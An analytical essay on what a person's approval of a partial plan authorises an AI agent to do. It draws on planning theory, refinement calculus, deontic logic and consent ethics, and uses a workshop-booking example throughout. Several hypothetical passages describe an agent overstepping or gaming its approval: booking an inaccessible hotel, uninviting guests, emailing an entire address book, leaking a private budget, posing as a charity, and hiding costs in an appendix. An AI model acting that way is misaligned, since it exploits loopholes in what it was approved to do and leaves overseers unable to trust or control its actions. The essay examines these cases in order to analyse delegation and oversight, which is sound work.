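An approver who has read only an early version of a plan may later want to know whether the plan allowed the steps the agent took. Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang developed a formal answer in 1995, which Ihrig and Kambhampati summarize in *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures*. They treat a partial plan P as shorthand for the set of all fully specified action sequences that are consistent with its constraints. They call this the candidate set and write it ⟨⟨P⟩⟩. Each sequence in it is a completion of the plan.

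### Plans as sets

Ihrig and Kambhampati's planner starts from a null plan that contains two dummy steps. The effects of the first are the facts at the outset, and the preconditions of the second are the goals. The null plan excludes nothing, so its candidate set contains every possible sequence of actions, including the many that never produce a workshop. The planner then adds constraints until it reaches a solution, which is a sequence that an agent can carry out and that achieves the goals. A new constraint can remove candidates but cannot add any, so if P′ is P with one more constraint,

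⟨⟨P′⟩⟩ ⊆ ⟨⟨P⟩⟩.

A refinement therefore never allows a completion that the earlier plan excluded, but a revision can, for example when an agent moves the workshop to another city.

Some constraints assign a value to an open choice, and others forbid a value, such as "the venue is not a ferry". Ordering constraints put one step before another and leave the order of the other steps open. For example, the agent has to book a venue before it prints the programme, but it can book the caterer before or after either step. A causal link records why a step is in the plan. The link ⟨s, p, s′⟩ means that step s makes condition p true and step s′ needs p.

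Suppose the agent places a provisional hold on a hall and later pays the deposit, which it can do only while the hold lasts. A causal link runs from placing the hold to paying the deposit. The agent also plans to clear out its old provisional holds, which would cancel this one too. If the clear-out could fall between the hold and the deposit, it is a threat to the link. The planner removes the threat by adding an ordering constraint that puts the clear-out either before the hold (demotion) or after the deposit (promotion). The other kind of flaw is an open condition, which is something a step needs that no causal link yet supplies. The planner fixes it by linking the condition to a step that supplies it, either a new step or one already in the plan.

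*Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes partial-order planning as a least-commitment strategy that looks for flexible plans so that the agent can leave decisions until execution. For example, three independent bookings can be made in six orders, but only two if the venue must be booked first. Planners can also start with a finished plan and delete orderings it doesn't need, which allows more completions while keeping the plan valid. Finding the version with the fewest orderings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every plan. One method, in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026), links each fact that a step needs to the earliest step that could supply it, then reorders any steps that threaten those links.

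Since the null plan admits every sequence, a candidate may contain steps that the plan doesn't list. On this definition, a plan that lists a venue, a hotel and a caterer also admits a completion in which the agent emails everyone in the approver's address book, which few approvers would expect. A useful count of completions requires a closed list of what the agent may do.

### Twelve workshops

Suppose the approved plan fixes the date, the city and a spending limit of €12,000, and has the agent book one venue, one hotel for the speakers and one caterer, and do nothing else. The agent finds a library hall for €2,000, a college for €3,000 and a conference centre for €6,000. It finds hotels for €4,000 and €7,000, and caterers for €1,000 and €2,000. Leaving aside the order of the bookings, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, with these totals in euros:

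| Venue | €4,000 hotel, €1,000 caterer | €4,000 hotel, €2,000 caterer | €7,000 hotel, €1,000 caterer | €7,000 hotel, €2,000 caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library (€2,000) | 7,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| College (€3,000) | 8,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| Conference centre (€6,000) | 11,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |

Ten of the twelve fit the budget. The two that don't both pair the conference centre with the dearer hotel.

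One of the speakers uses a wheelchair, and the €4,000 hotel has no step-free access. The approver would immediately reject that hotel if she saw it, but the plan doesn't mention access. Six of the ten combinations within budget include that hotel, which leaves four that she would accept.

The agent now books the conference centre. This breaks no stated constraint and leaves two combinations within budget, but both use the €4,000 hotel, so neither is acceptable. The booking leaves too little money for the accessible hotel. If the conference centre itself has ramps and lifts throughout, an approver who checked only this booking would find nothing wrong, even if she checked it for access.

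The number of completions a choice leaves open is a poor guide to whether any of them are good. An agent that always kept as many options open as it could would have avoided the mistake of booking the conference centre, even without knowing about the wheelchair, because booking the library or the college leaves four combinations within budget and the conference centre leaves only two. But if it had started with the hotel, it would have picked the wrong one, because the €4,000 hotel fits six combinations within budget and the €7,000 hotel fits only four.

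### Does some completion succeed, or does every one?

"Arrange the workshop" is a high-level step, and someone who asks whether it will succeed may mean either of two things. On the angelic reading, the step succeeds if at least one of its completions does, as though a helpful angel will make the remaining choices. On the demonic reading, it succeeds only if all of them do:

- Angelic: ∃c ∈ ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ such that c succeeds.
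- Demonic: ∀c ∈ ⟨⟨P⟩⟩, c succeeds.

In *The Shadow Knows* (2006), the computer scientist Carroll Morgan describes the demon as taking the worst alternative whenever there is a choice. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, illustrate the difference between angelic and demonic choice with a two-line program. The first line sets x to either 1 or 2. The second does nothing if x is 1 and aborts if x is 2, meaning that anything may happen. If the choice is angelic, the program sets x to 1 and ends safely, but if it is demonic, they treat the whole program as equivalent to one that aborts, because it might abort.

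The two readings can be applied to the workshop at each stage, with the approver's real wishes as the test of success:

| Booked so far | Completions within budget | Of these, acceptable | Is some completion acceptable? | Is every one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Library or college | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| €7,000 hotel | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Conference centre | 2 | 0 | No | No |

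Once the agent has booked the €7,000 hotel, the approver can stop worrying about access, because every completion within budget would suit her. Before any booking, she has only the angelic assurance that at least one good completion exists. An agent choosing at random among the ten completions would pick a good one 40% of the time.

Planning programs often use the angelic reading because the planner will make the remaining choices itself. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, use it to steer a simulated robot past doors that open only when the robot presses the right switches. They credit the approach, called angelic semantics, to Marthi and colleagues. A high-level step is a set of detailed plans, such as every path that stays inside region 2 and ends in region 3, and a refinement is a smaller set inside it. The planner computes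 a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the best path without listing the paths, and discards a high-level plan when its lower bound is higher than another plan's upper bound. With this method, Vega-Brown and Roy found near-optimal plans for problems with 10¹³ states.

The same calculation would have ruled out the conference centre if the plan had included the access requirement. The cheapest way to complete the plan with that venue and an accessible hotel costs 6,000 + 7,000 + 1,000 = €14,000, which is over the limit, so the planner could have dropped the venue without looking at any caterers. But the method's usefulness depends on how it ranks completions. Vega-Brown and Roy rank them by cost, and the cheapest completion of the workshop plan, at €7,000, uses the hotel that the approver would reject.

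Some summaries of plans combine both readings. In *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, de Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017) work out what can be said in advance about a goal in a belief-desire-intention agent's plan library. They define a goal's precondition as one that guarantees at least one successful way of achieving the goal. Its "must" effects hold after every successful way of achieving it. Its "may" effects, which other researchers had already defined, hold after at least one. For the workshop, "the speakers have beds" is a must effect and "the speakers' hotel has no step-free access" is a may effect. An approver who saw the may effect listed would probably object in time. But it can be listed only if somebody has given the agent a way to represent step-free access.

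It also matters who makes the remaining choices. The agent can choose which hotel to ask, but not whether the hotel says yes. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, treat the agent's choices as angelic and the environment's reactions as "devilish". They call a plan weak if it works when the environment cooperates and strong if it works however the environment reacts. In their example, a driver's tyre may go flat on any stretch of road. The driver can take a short route through a town with no spare tyre or a longer one with a spare at every stop. The short route is a weak plan, while the longer one is strong as long as the driver changes the tyre whenever it goes flat.

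An approver who steps back after approving the plan doesn't control the choice of hotel any more than she controls the weather, so she has reason to treat as demonic the choices that the agent treats as angelic. In *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) describe programs and specifications as contracts between independent agents. When a contract offers an agent several alternatives, the agent keeps to it by carrying out any one of them. On those terms, an agent that books the €4,000 hotel has kept to the contract, but whether the approver has therefore accepted that hotel is a separate question.

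McIver, Meinicke and Morgan (2010), in *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference*, point out that computer scientists use demonic choice to mean either that the writer of a specification doesn't care which alternative occurs or that nobody can predict which one will. The approver's silence about the hotel fits neither meaning very well. She does care which hotel the agent books, and she would have said so if the question had occurred to her.

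### When a high-level plan can always be filled in

Ideally, an agent could make its main decisions first and be sure that it could then fill in the details. This is possible when the way a problem is divided into levels has what Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang (1994) named the downward refinement property, meaning that every solution at the higher level can be refined into a solution at the lower one. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, notes that this property is rarely guaranteed in real planning problems.

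Helmert traces the difficulty to ABSTRIPS, an early planner that first solved a problem with some of the preconditions removed, then restored them and filled the gaps. If a designer removes the wrong preconditions, the first step of the simplified plan may be harder to carry out than the whole original task. Later researchers looked for good ways to choose the levels of simplification. Josh Tenenberg's upward solution property requires that whenever a detailed solution exists, a simplified one exists too. This prevents the planner from wrongly giving up at the simplified level, but it can still choose a simplified plan that can't be expanded into a detailed solution.

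In the workshop example, choosing a venue is the higher level of the plan. If the only requirement is to stay within the spending limit, the downward refinement property holds, because the plan can be completed with any of the three venues. If the workshop must also have step-free access, the property fails, because the plan can't be completed with the conference centre. Bacchus and Yang analysed such cases by assuming that a higher-level plan can be refined with some probability p below 1. For an agent that picks a venue at random and must meet both requirements, p is 2/3.

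The property fails here because the bookings share a budget. In Helmert's example, cars carry parcels within a city and a truck carries them between cities. Once a planner has decided which vehicle takes each parcel, it can plan each vehicle's route separately, since no vehicle's movements depend on the others. An approver could make the workshop more like this by dividing the budget in advance, with at most €3,000 for the venue, €7,000 for the hotel and €2,000 for the caterer. That would rule out the conference centre and leave eight combinations. The approver would lose two combinations that were within the total limit, neither of which she wanted. The agent could still pick the wrong hotel, but the accessible one would stay affordable whichever venue it booked.

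A planning program that reaches a dead end can go back and try something else. Ihrig and Kambhampati describe a planner that reuses an old plan for flying one package to an airport when the new task has two packages. If the second package lies on the plane's route, the planner can extend the old plan. Otherwise it may have to undo earlier decisions, and it then records which goals conflicted to avoid repeating the mistake. Undoing these decisions takes only computing time, but an agent that has paid for a conference centre may be unable to reverse the decision. Vega-Brown and Roy mention a robot planner by Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez that settles small details arbitrarily and relies on the robot being able to reverse its actions. The workshop agent could settle details in the same way if it made refundable bookings.

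Banihashemi and colleagues also prove that if an agent has a strong plan at the higher level and can always complete each high-level action at the lower level, then some refinement of the plan is strong at the lower level too. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives a related result for an agent that has complete information about the details and a high-level model that correctly reflects the low-level one. Neither result would have helped the speaker in the wheelchair, because the theorems cover the goal as written and don't account for a requirement missing from both levels.

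### What the agent may change

The email to everyone in the address book shows a weakness in candidate sets, which admit any step that the constraints do not exclude. Computer scientists who derive programs from specifications use a notation that works the other way round. Morgan introduced it in a paper reprinted in *On the Refinement Calculus*, by Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988). His specification statement has the form

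w: [pre, post]

and means: starting from a state in which pre holds, reach a state in which post holds, and change only the variables listed in w. Cavalcanti and colleagues call w the frame.

Morgan illustrates the frame with the simple goal of making x equal to y. If the frame contains only x, the program has to set x to the value of y. If it contains both, the program may instead change y to match x, or change both to some third value. For the workshop, suppose the goal is that every guest has a bed. An agent whose frame contains only the hotel booking has to reserve more rooms. If the frame also contains the guest list, the agent can achieve the goal by uninviting people.

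This seems to be a better model than a candidate set of what an approver has in mind when she approves a short plan, since she presumably expects everything she hasn't mentioned to stay the same. But the agent cannot book anything without spending money, so the bank balance has to be in the frame, and then only the postcondition protects it. The frame also covers only what the model represents as a variable, so it cannot protect the approver's good relations with the college if nobody has represented them.

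The precondition leaves a larger gap. Morgan defines the statement by what must be true beforehand for the program to be sure of reaching a result R:

w: [pre, post] ⟨R⟩ = pre ∧ (∀w. post ⇒ R)

In words, pre must hold, and every way of setting the variables in w that achieves post must also achieve R. If pre is false, the right-hand side is false and the specification guarantees nothing, not even that variables outside the frame stay unchanged. Suppose the precondition is that some venue in the city is free that week. If none is, an agent that spends the money on a boat trip has not violated the specification. A sensible approver would want the agent to stop and ask, but she would have to specify that separately.

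One program refines another, in Morgan's sense, if it satisfies every specification that the other satisfies. His example is a program that halves a number divisible by 2 and takes a third of a number divisible by 3. Given 6, it may return 3 or 2. A version that always tries 2 first will always return 3 for 6, which is acceptable because the original program allowed 3. In Morgan's account, refining one part of a program also refines the whole, so programmers can fill in the parts separately. An agent that had to recheck the whole workshop plan after every small decision would lose much of the benefit of a partial plan.

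But a series of correct refinements can still end in a specification that nobody can carry out. Morgan describes a programmer who wants to make x zero and mistakenly decides that the last instruction will copy y into x. The rules then require the earlier instructions to make y zero while changing only x. No program can do this, even though the derivation contains no error. Morgan calls such specifications miracles because they would satisfy any requirement if a computer could run them. They pass the demonic test trivially because they have no completions that could fail.

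If the approver had written step-free access into the plan, booking the conference centre would have left the agent with an impossible task, which Morgan calls a miracle. It would have had to find an accessible hotel and a caterer for €6,000, when the cheapest pair costs €8,000. By Morgan's test, a specification is feasible only if, whenever pre holds, some setting of the variables in w makes post true. An agent that ran this test before each booking would have rejected the conference centre.

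### Secrets that refinement gives away

A refinement can satisfy every constraint in a plan and still remove a protection the plan provided. Suppose the agent may open negotiations with the hotel at any figure from €3,000 to €7,000, and the approver has a private maximum in that range. If the agent always opens at her maximum, every offer is permitted, but a hotel manager who knows how the agent works can infer the maximum from the first offer.

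Computer scientists call this the Refinement Paradox. In a longer version of *The Shadow Knows* (2007), Morgan states it for a visible variable v and a hidden variable h that take values from the same set T:

v :∈ T ⊑ v := h

"Choose any v from T" can be refined (⊑) to "set v to h", because h is one of the values in T. The original program reveals nothing about h, but the refinement reveals it completely to an observer who, as in the hotel case, knows the program.

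The paradox arises because the spending limit applies to each completion separately, whereas secrecy depends on the whole set. If every completion in a set costs less than €12,000, so does every completion in any subset. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) calls such requirements subset-closed, meaning that if a set of behaviours satisfies the requirement, so do all its subsets. Refinement only removes completions, so it preserves these requirements. But to keep the maximum secret, the agent must be able to make the same offer whatever the maximum is, and refinement may remove the completions that allow this. Fairness can be lost in the same way. If the plan allows any order of speakers, an agent that always puts the sponsor's employees first is unfair, even though every programme it produces is permitted.

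Morgan's solution is to add a "shadow" variable H, the set of values that h might have as far as the observer can tell. Choosing v without regard to h leaves H unchanged, while setting v to h shrinks H to a single value. He allows a refinement only if it does not shrink H. He also shows that the observer must be treated as remembering earlier values of v, so a program that copies h into v and then overwrites v with zero still reveals h. By the same reasoning, an agent that opens at the private maximum cannot undo the disclosure by sending a lower offer later.

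McIver and colleagues extend this approach to observers who gain partial information. In their example, a program picks one of three boxes at random and draws a ball from it. One box holds two black balls, one holds a black and a white, and one holds two white. An observer who guesses the box with two white balls is right one time in three before the draw, and two times in three after seeing a white ball. McIver and colleagues test whether a program reveals more than its specification does, not whether it is secure in itself. An approver can therefore permit some disclosure, such as telling the hotel roughly how many speakers are coming. But if the approved plan already has the agent open at her maximum, an agent that reveals the maximum also passes the test.

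## Does accepting a plan mean accepting every completion?

An agent that books the €4,000 hotel breaks no constraint in the approved plan, but the approver would have rejected that hotel immediately. She has still accepted it if acceptance distributes, meaning that anyone who accepts a partial plan also accepts each of its completions. Logicians met the same difficulty in short sentences, such as an order to post a letter.

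### Posting the letter or burning it

An early proposal for reasoning with commands applied the logic of statements to them. "Post the letter" has a matching statement, "The letter is posted", and one command follows from another if its matching statement follows from the other's. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out an awkward result, now called Ross's paradox. If the letter is posted, then it is posted or burned, so "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter". Someone who is told to post the letter and burns it has therefore carried out a command that follows from the one he received.

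The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted the inference anyway. A possible defence is that the person who burns the letter fulfils the weaker command but still disobeys the original, so he has no excuse. This defence works as long as whoever acts still knows the original command. Suppose the approver accepts a plan to book a hotel with step-free access, and her agent passes the job to a second agent with the instruction "Book a hotel". The instruction follows from the plan in the same way as in Ross's example, and the second agent can satisfy it by booking a hotel without step-free access, which she would reject.

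Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, defines a command's meaning by the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. Burning the letter complies with "Post the letter or burn it" but plays no part in complying with "Post the letter", which is a good reason to deny that the second command entails the first. Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, grants that this is an elegant answer to Ross's paradox but offers counterexamples to Fine's treatment of commands joined by "and".

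### Free choice

Suppose the approver tells the agent, "You may book the library or the college." The agent will naturally conclude that it may book the library and that it may book the college, though perhaps not both. With P for "it is permitted that", the inference is:

P(a ∨ b) → P(a) ∧ P(b)

Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, does not contain this rule. Georg Henrik von Wright called the mismatch the paradox of free choice permission in 1968, and Hans Kamp showed in 1973 why adding the rule would not help. Let a be "the agent books the library" and b be "the agent empties the bank account":

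1. P(a), which the approver has granted.
2. P(a ∨ b), since whatever makes a true makes "a or b" true.
3. P(b), by free choice.

Permission to book a library has become permission to do anything at all. The second line is Ross's inference again, applied to a permission.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) reviews a common solution, which is to distinguish weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, which in the usual semantics requires only that at least one acceptable course of events include it. Strong permission obeys the free choice rule and is "anti-monotonic", meaning that if a entails b, permission for b implies permission for a. Every completion of a plan entails the plan, so strong permission for a plan is permission for all its completions. Weak and strong permission thus match the angelic and demonic tests, respectively. Before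 the agent has booked anything, the workshop plan is weakly but not strongly permitted.

Neither kind fits what she did when she approved the plan. If she gave only weak permission to book a hotel, the agent knows that some hotel is acceptable but may not yet book any particular one. If she gave strong permission, it may book the one with steps at the door. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) proposes a guarded rule that falls between the two. Writing Pₛ for strong and P𝓌 for weak permission:

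Pₛ(a ∨ b) ∧ P𝓌(a) → Pₛ(a)

Permission to choose covers an option only if nothing else forbids it. If an approver says "any hotel under €8,000" but has a standing rule that venues must be accessible, they have not permitted an inaccessible hotel that costs €4,000.

Starr's *Expressing permission* (2016) distinguishes granting a permission from describing one. If the approver's assistant reports, "You may book the library or the college, I forget which," the agent has no free choice, even though almost the same sentence could grant one. On Starr's account, granting permission changes a ranking of what is preferable, and the permission can expire when new information comes in. This suits plans well, because "Book either hotel" may lapse once a speaker mentions a wheelchair, without anyone withdrawing it.

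Bernard Williams was more sceptical. In *Imperative inference* he allowed that two commands are inconsistent when nobody could obey both, but denied that one can in general infer a command from others. *Is Imperative Inference Impossible?* attributes to him the argument that any two commands presuppose different permissions. "Book the library or the college" leaves the agent free to book the library. "Don't book the library" removes that freedom, so a speaker who adds it has changed her mind rather than supplied a second premise from which to infer "Book the college". This seems too strict for plans, since people often narrow a choice they had always meant to narrow. But the argument does capture how an approver's objection to one completion can seem to the agent like a change of plan, even when she sees it as a reminder of what she meant.

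### Satisfactory plans and smashed windows

Ross's inference moves from a plan to something less definite, but an agent filling in a plan has to move the other way. In 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic for that direction. As *A logic and semantics for imperatives* explains, he replaced truth with satisfactoriness. A command is satisfactory if obeying it would fulfil the wishes behind it, and good reasoning should never lead from a satisfactory command to an unsatisfactory one. The resulting rule turns ordinary entailment round. Writing ⊢ for ordinary entailment and ⊢ₛ for Kenny's:

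A ⊢ₛ B if and only if B ⊢ A

Kenny's rule lets an agent infer "Hold the workshop in the city's library" from "Hold the workshop in the city", because doing the second thing inferred guarantees the first. Ross's inference from "Post the letter" to "Post the letter or burn it" fails under this rule, since posting or burning the letter doesn't guarantee posting it. An agent cannot safely use both rules, because Ross's takes it from "a" to "a or b" and Kenny's then takes it from "a or b" to "b". The agent could therefore get from any plan to any other, which is the same result as Kamp's disaster, derived differently.

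Used alone, Kenny's rule still allows far too much. "Open the door and smash the window" entails "Open the door", so the agent may infer the longer command from the shorter. In the same way, it may infer "Hold the workshop and email everyone in the address book" from "Hold the workshop". It may even infer a contradictory plan, because a contradiction entails everything.

The natural repair is to add the approver's other aims as premises and accept only a plan that achieves all of them. If the only aim is to open the door, then opening it and smashing the window will do. If the approver also wants the window to stay whole, the inference fails. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. When the date, the city and the budget are the only premises, all ten affordable combinations follow, but only four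 still follow when step-free access for every speaker is added.

The added aim also makes "Open the door" unsatisfactory, because that plan leaves open whether the window gets smashed. If the premises included all of the approver's aims, hardly any partial plan would follow from them, since nearly every partial plan has some completion that she would hate. Satisfactoriness, applied strictly, is the demonic test. An approver who sensibly accepts a short plan must therefore be relying on the agent to complete it well, rather than judging that the plan is enough to secure everything she wants.

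*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) proposes a looser standard, under which a plan should satisfy some of a person's important ends, be consistent with others, and conflict with as few as possible. A partial plan can meet this standard, because consistency requires only that the remaining ends are still achievable. The standard also allows a rational plan to sacrifice some desires. But the agent would need to know how much each end matters. If it only counted conflicts, it might give up one speaker's access to satisfy two trivial preferences about lunch.

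Kenny later conceded a further limit, which Elizabeth Anscombe had pressed him on. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) quotes his admission that, without a logic of how people describe actions, his system would be one "ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers". Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Kenny's logic compares states of affairs, but an approver also cares how the agent brings them about. For example, an agent can get the same hotel discount by asking for it or by pretending to work for a charity.

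Conversely, accepting a complete plan does not imply accepting each step on its own. The same paper reports Michael Martin's point that "X and Y" can be highly desirable when "X" is not, because doing X without Y would be very bad and is the much likelier result of trying. An approver may be glad for the agent to announce a venue and secure it, but dismayed if it announces the venue and then stops.

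The logic of satisfactoriness does not distinguish smashing the window, which is an extra action on top of opening the door, from booking the inaccessible €4,000 hotel, which is one way of doing what the plan calls for. A designer can exclude most extra actions by limiting what the agent may change, as Morgan's frame does. Such limits won't exclude the bad hotel, because the agent must book some hotel.

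### Consent under a description

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, gives a reason to think that accepting a plan does not mean accepting even the ways of carrying it out. She argues that consent, like belief, is a propositional attitude, directed at a proposition that describes an act or situation in a particular way. Such attitudes are referentially opaque, which means that replacing one description with another of the same thing can make a true report of the attitude false. Suppose the approver accepts that the agent will book the cheapest hotel, and the cheapest hotel is the one with steps at the entrance. It doesn't follow that she accepts that the agent will book a hotel with steps at the entrance.

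O'Neill concludes that consent to a proposal does not automatically extend to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its "more specific aspects". Completions are more specific versions of a plan, so by this argument, accepting a plan is not enough to accept its completions. In her medical examples, a patient may agree to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would imply, in which case she has not consented to receiving the bad news. Another patient may agree to an operation but not think he consented even to its likely consequences.

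O'Neill also doesn't think that failing to object counts as tacit consent. If it did, people would have consented to nearly everything. They stay silent because they haven't noticed something, don't understand it, are tired, or fear the consequences of objecting. Someone who approves a long plan without objecting to its fortieth line may not have read that far.

The argument is convincing about the approver's state of mind, but it is less clear that permission is opaque in the same way. If someone lends a neighbour her car without knowing that it is the oldest in the street, she has still let him drive the oldest car in the street. He needn't ask again under that description. The hotel case differs because the approver cares whether her speakers can get through the door, while the lender doesn't care how old her car is compared with her neighbours' cars. If that is the difference, a change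 of description matters when it introduces something that bears on the person's aims, and an agent can't tell from opacity alone which changes do that.

O'Neill could reply that permission needs understanding to be valid. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends the general requirement that people who consent must understand what they are authorising. But they cannot need to understand every detail. O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* calls "complete, wholly specific consent" an illusion, and gives consent procedures the more modest purpose of assuring people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, add that more specific consent is not always ethically better. On their view, consent sets aside particular obligations or prohibitions that would otherwise apply.

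On this modest view, what the agent left out of its proposal matters more than how many details the approver considered. O'Neill says that consent may be misdirected when a proposal withholds part of the truth. If the agent knew about the steps but described the hotel only as "central, €4,000", her approval does little to justify the booking. If the agent had no information about access either, it has not deceived her, but she still hasn't accepted a hotel with steps.

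### The package deal

An approver can know exactly what a plan will bring about without intending all of it. Bratman illustrated this with two imaginary pilots in the 1987 book, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because he expects that killing the children will terrorise the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, but after much worry he has decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Both pilots expect the children to die, but on the common view only Terror Bomber intends it. For Strategic Bomber the deaths are a side effect, neither his goal nor a means to it.

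The traditional principle of double effect builds on this contrast to say that someone may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means. Bratman was more interested in the psychology. In his theory, someone who intends a result looks for means to it, rules out conflicting options and tries to bring it about. Peet, in *Contrastive Intentions*, applies these signs of intention to a man whom a billionaire pays to pump poisonous gas into a house. The man carries on after finding a family inside, but he isn't looking for ways to make sure they die, and he could happily take an option that spared them if he would still be paid. The same signs also distinguish the two pilots. If the school closed for the day, Terror Bomber would need a new plan, while Strategic Bomber would be relieved.

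In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story leaves out too much about what the pilots believe. If both have the same beliefs about what will weaken the enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children, and that unwarranted choice may be why he seems worse. This objection weakens the example as support for the moral rule, but the two men are still trying to do different things.

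The problem of the package deal arises when one asks what Strategic Bomber decided. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets it out as three claims that cannot all be true:

- A fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of her action without intending it.
- If she considered that side effect while deliberating, her decision to act includes a decision to bring it about.
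- A rational person intends whatever she decides to do.

Suppose the agent's plan for the workshop includes a note that using the college hall will make a student choir miss its last rehearsal before a concert. The approver considers the effect on the choir and approves the plan. The second claim implies that she has decided that the choir will miss its rehearsal, and the third then implies that she intends this. But according to the first claim, she need not intend it.

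Gilbert Harman gives up the second claim. He argues that decisions should be economical, so it is enough for her to decide on the hall and merely believe that the choir will suffer. Rozeboom replies with the example of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview and only predicts that he will leave his child at school. Rozeboom argues that the father hasn't settled what to do, because he hasn't become willing to accept the consequence that made the choice hard.

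Bratman keeps the second claim and gives up the third. A person who has seriously considered a side effect should see that she is choosing a whole scenario, and he thinks this takes only "a certain clear-headedness and intellectual honesty". If she doesn't see this, she may note each bad effect, set it aside and never weigh them together. She can still intend less than she chooses, because she may have a policy, such as not setting out to harm students, that conflicts with intending the side effect.

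His critics think the policy cannot explain all of this. Rozeboom points out that an approver with no relevant policy would then have no reason not to intend the whole scenario, although it seems just as possible for her to accept the choir's loss without intending it. Peet adds that if she does have a policy against harming students and knowingly chooses to harm some, she may be inconsistent even if she doesn't intend the harm.

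Rozeboom's alternative starts earlier, during deliberation. To consider an option, a person has to give it an end, so she forms a qualified intention to use the hall in order to hold the workshop, provided that she decides to use it. When she decides, she accepts the costs too, but her intention comes from the qualified one, which never included the choir. Peet finds this hard to accept because it denies that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning. He proposes instead that people intend one thing rather than another. The man with the gas intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live.

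Peet's proposal most clearly describes what the approver accepted. She accepted the choir losing its rehearsal in preference to the workshop losing its hall, but not in preference to the choir moving next door. So if the college offers the choir another room, the agent should welcome the offer and needs no new approval to do so. An agent that copied the whole approved scenario into its goals would instead have a reason to keep the choir out.

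The distinction is harder to apply to the hotel. Using the hall causes the lost rehearsal, and someone could prevent that loss while the workshop kept the hall. But the steps are part of the hotel, so the agent can't book the building without them. Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the chosen means that "I only foresaw it" sounds like a quibble.

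### What the approver could see

An approver who considers a side effect and approves the plan anyway has accepted that side effect as a downside of the plan. It can still be harmful, and her acceptance does not settle who is responsible for it. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the example of a vaccine maker that knows a few patients will die of side effects. If the benefits to public health are large enough, the vaccine maker is not to blame for those deaths, but it may still be acting wrongly in other ways, such as exploiting its staff or breaking promises.

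The case is different if the approver could have foreseen the effect but did not. The college's public calendar may list the rehearsal, where she could have found it in five minutes. Her failure to check may make her partly to blame, but it does not mean she accepted the cost. Rozeboom notes that someone who discovers a serious cost after deciding may reasonably become unsettled again, even though she now believes that her action has that cost. If believing that an action has a cost is not enough for accepting it, then having been able to believe it is certainly not enough. Counting every discoverable effect as accepted would also give an agent an incentive to put the calendar in an appendix, where the approver is less likely to see it.

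What the agent knew also matters. If it had read the calendar but left the choir out of its summary, it sought approval for a scenario it knew was incomplete, and the approver's carelessness would be a poor defence.

An act can stay within the approver's permission even when one of its unforeseeable effects does not. Suppose the agent books the library, and a burst pipe later floods the speakers' luggage. The approver never accepted the flood under any description, but she did accept booking a venue, so the booking is still permitted. If the agent learns before booking that the pipe might burst, however, the flood is foreseeable, and the agent can't rely on permission she gave when neither of them knew about the risk.

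### How far a yes has to reach

Every hotel booking is for a particular building, price, and set of terms, and the approver has usually considered few of these. If her acceptance covered nothing more specific than the words she read, approving "book a hotel" would permit no booking at all. Asking her about each detail would only postpone the problem, because each answer would leave out details too. It would also use up the time and attention that a partial plan is meant to save. O'Neill's own warning about fine print supports this argument, since people asked to approve too much can no longer judge any of it.

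Under full distribution, on the other hand, accepting a plan would mean accepting all of its completions, so an approval would cover more the less the approver was told. "Arrange a workshop" has vastly more completions than a plan that names the hotel. An agent could therefore obtain the widest authority by writing the vaguest proposal, and approval would lose its value as a check where a check is most useful. This is a stronger objection than that a few completions are bad, which might be an acceptable drawback of delegating.

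The case for distribution, though, requires only that the approver permit the agent to choose among completions, which it must do to get on with its work. She need not have decided on each completion or be willing to accept its drawbacks. A defeasible permission is enough. Under it, the agent may fill in a detail without asking unless that detail conflicts with something else she wants. This is the guarded free choice rule with her aims in place of explicit prohibitions. The agent may choose between the library and the college, but it may not book the hotel with steps if her aims include access for her speakers.

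The agent has to apply the guard to the completions a choice leaves open, as well as to the choice itself. Booking the conference centre conflicts with none of her individual aims, but it leaves no completion she would accept, so the guard has to rule out such choices too.

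## Whom does an approved plan bind, and to what?

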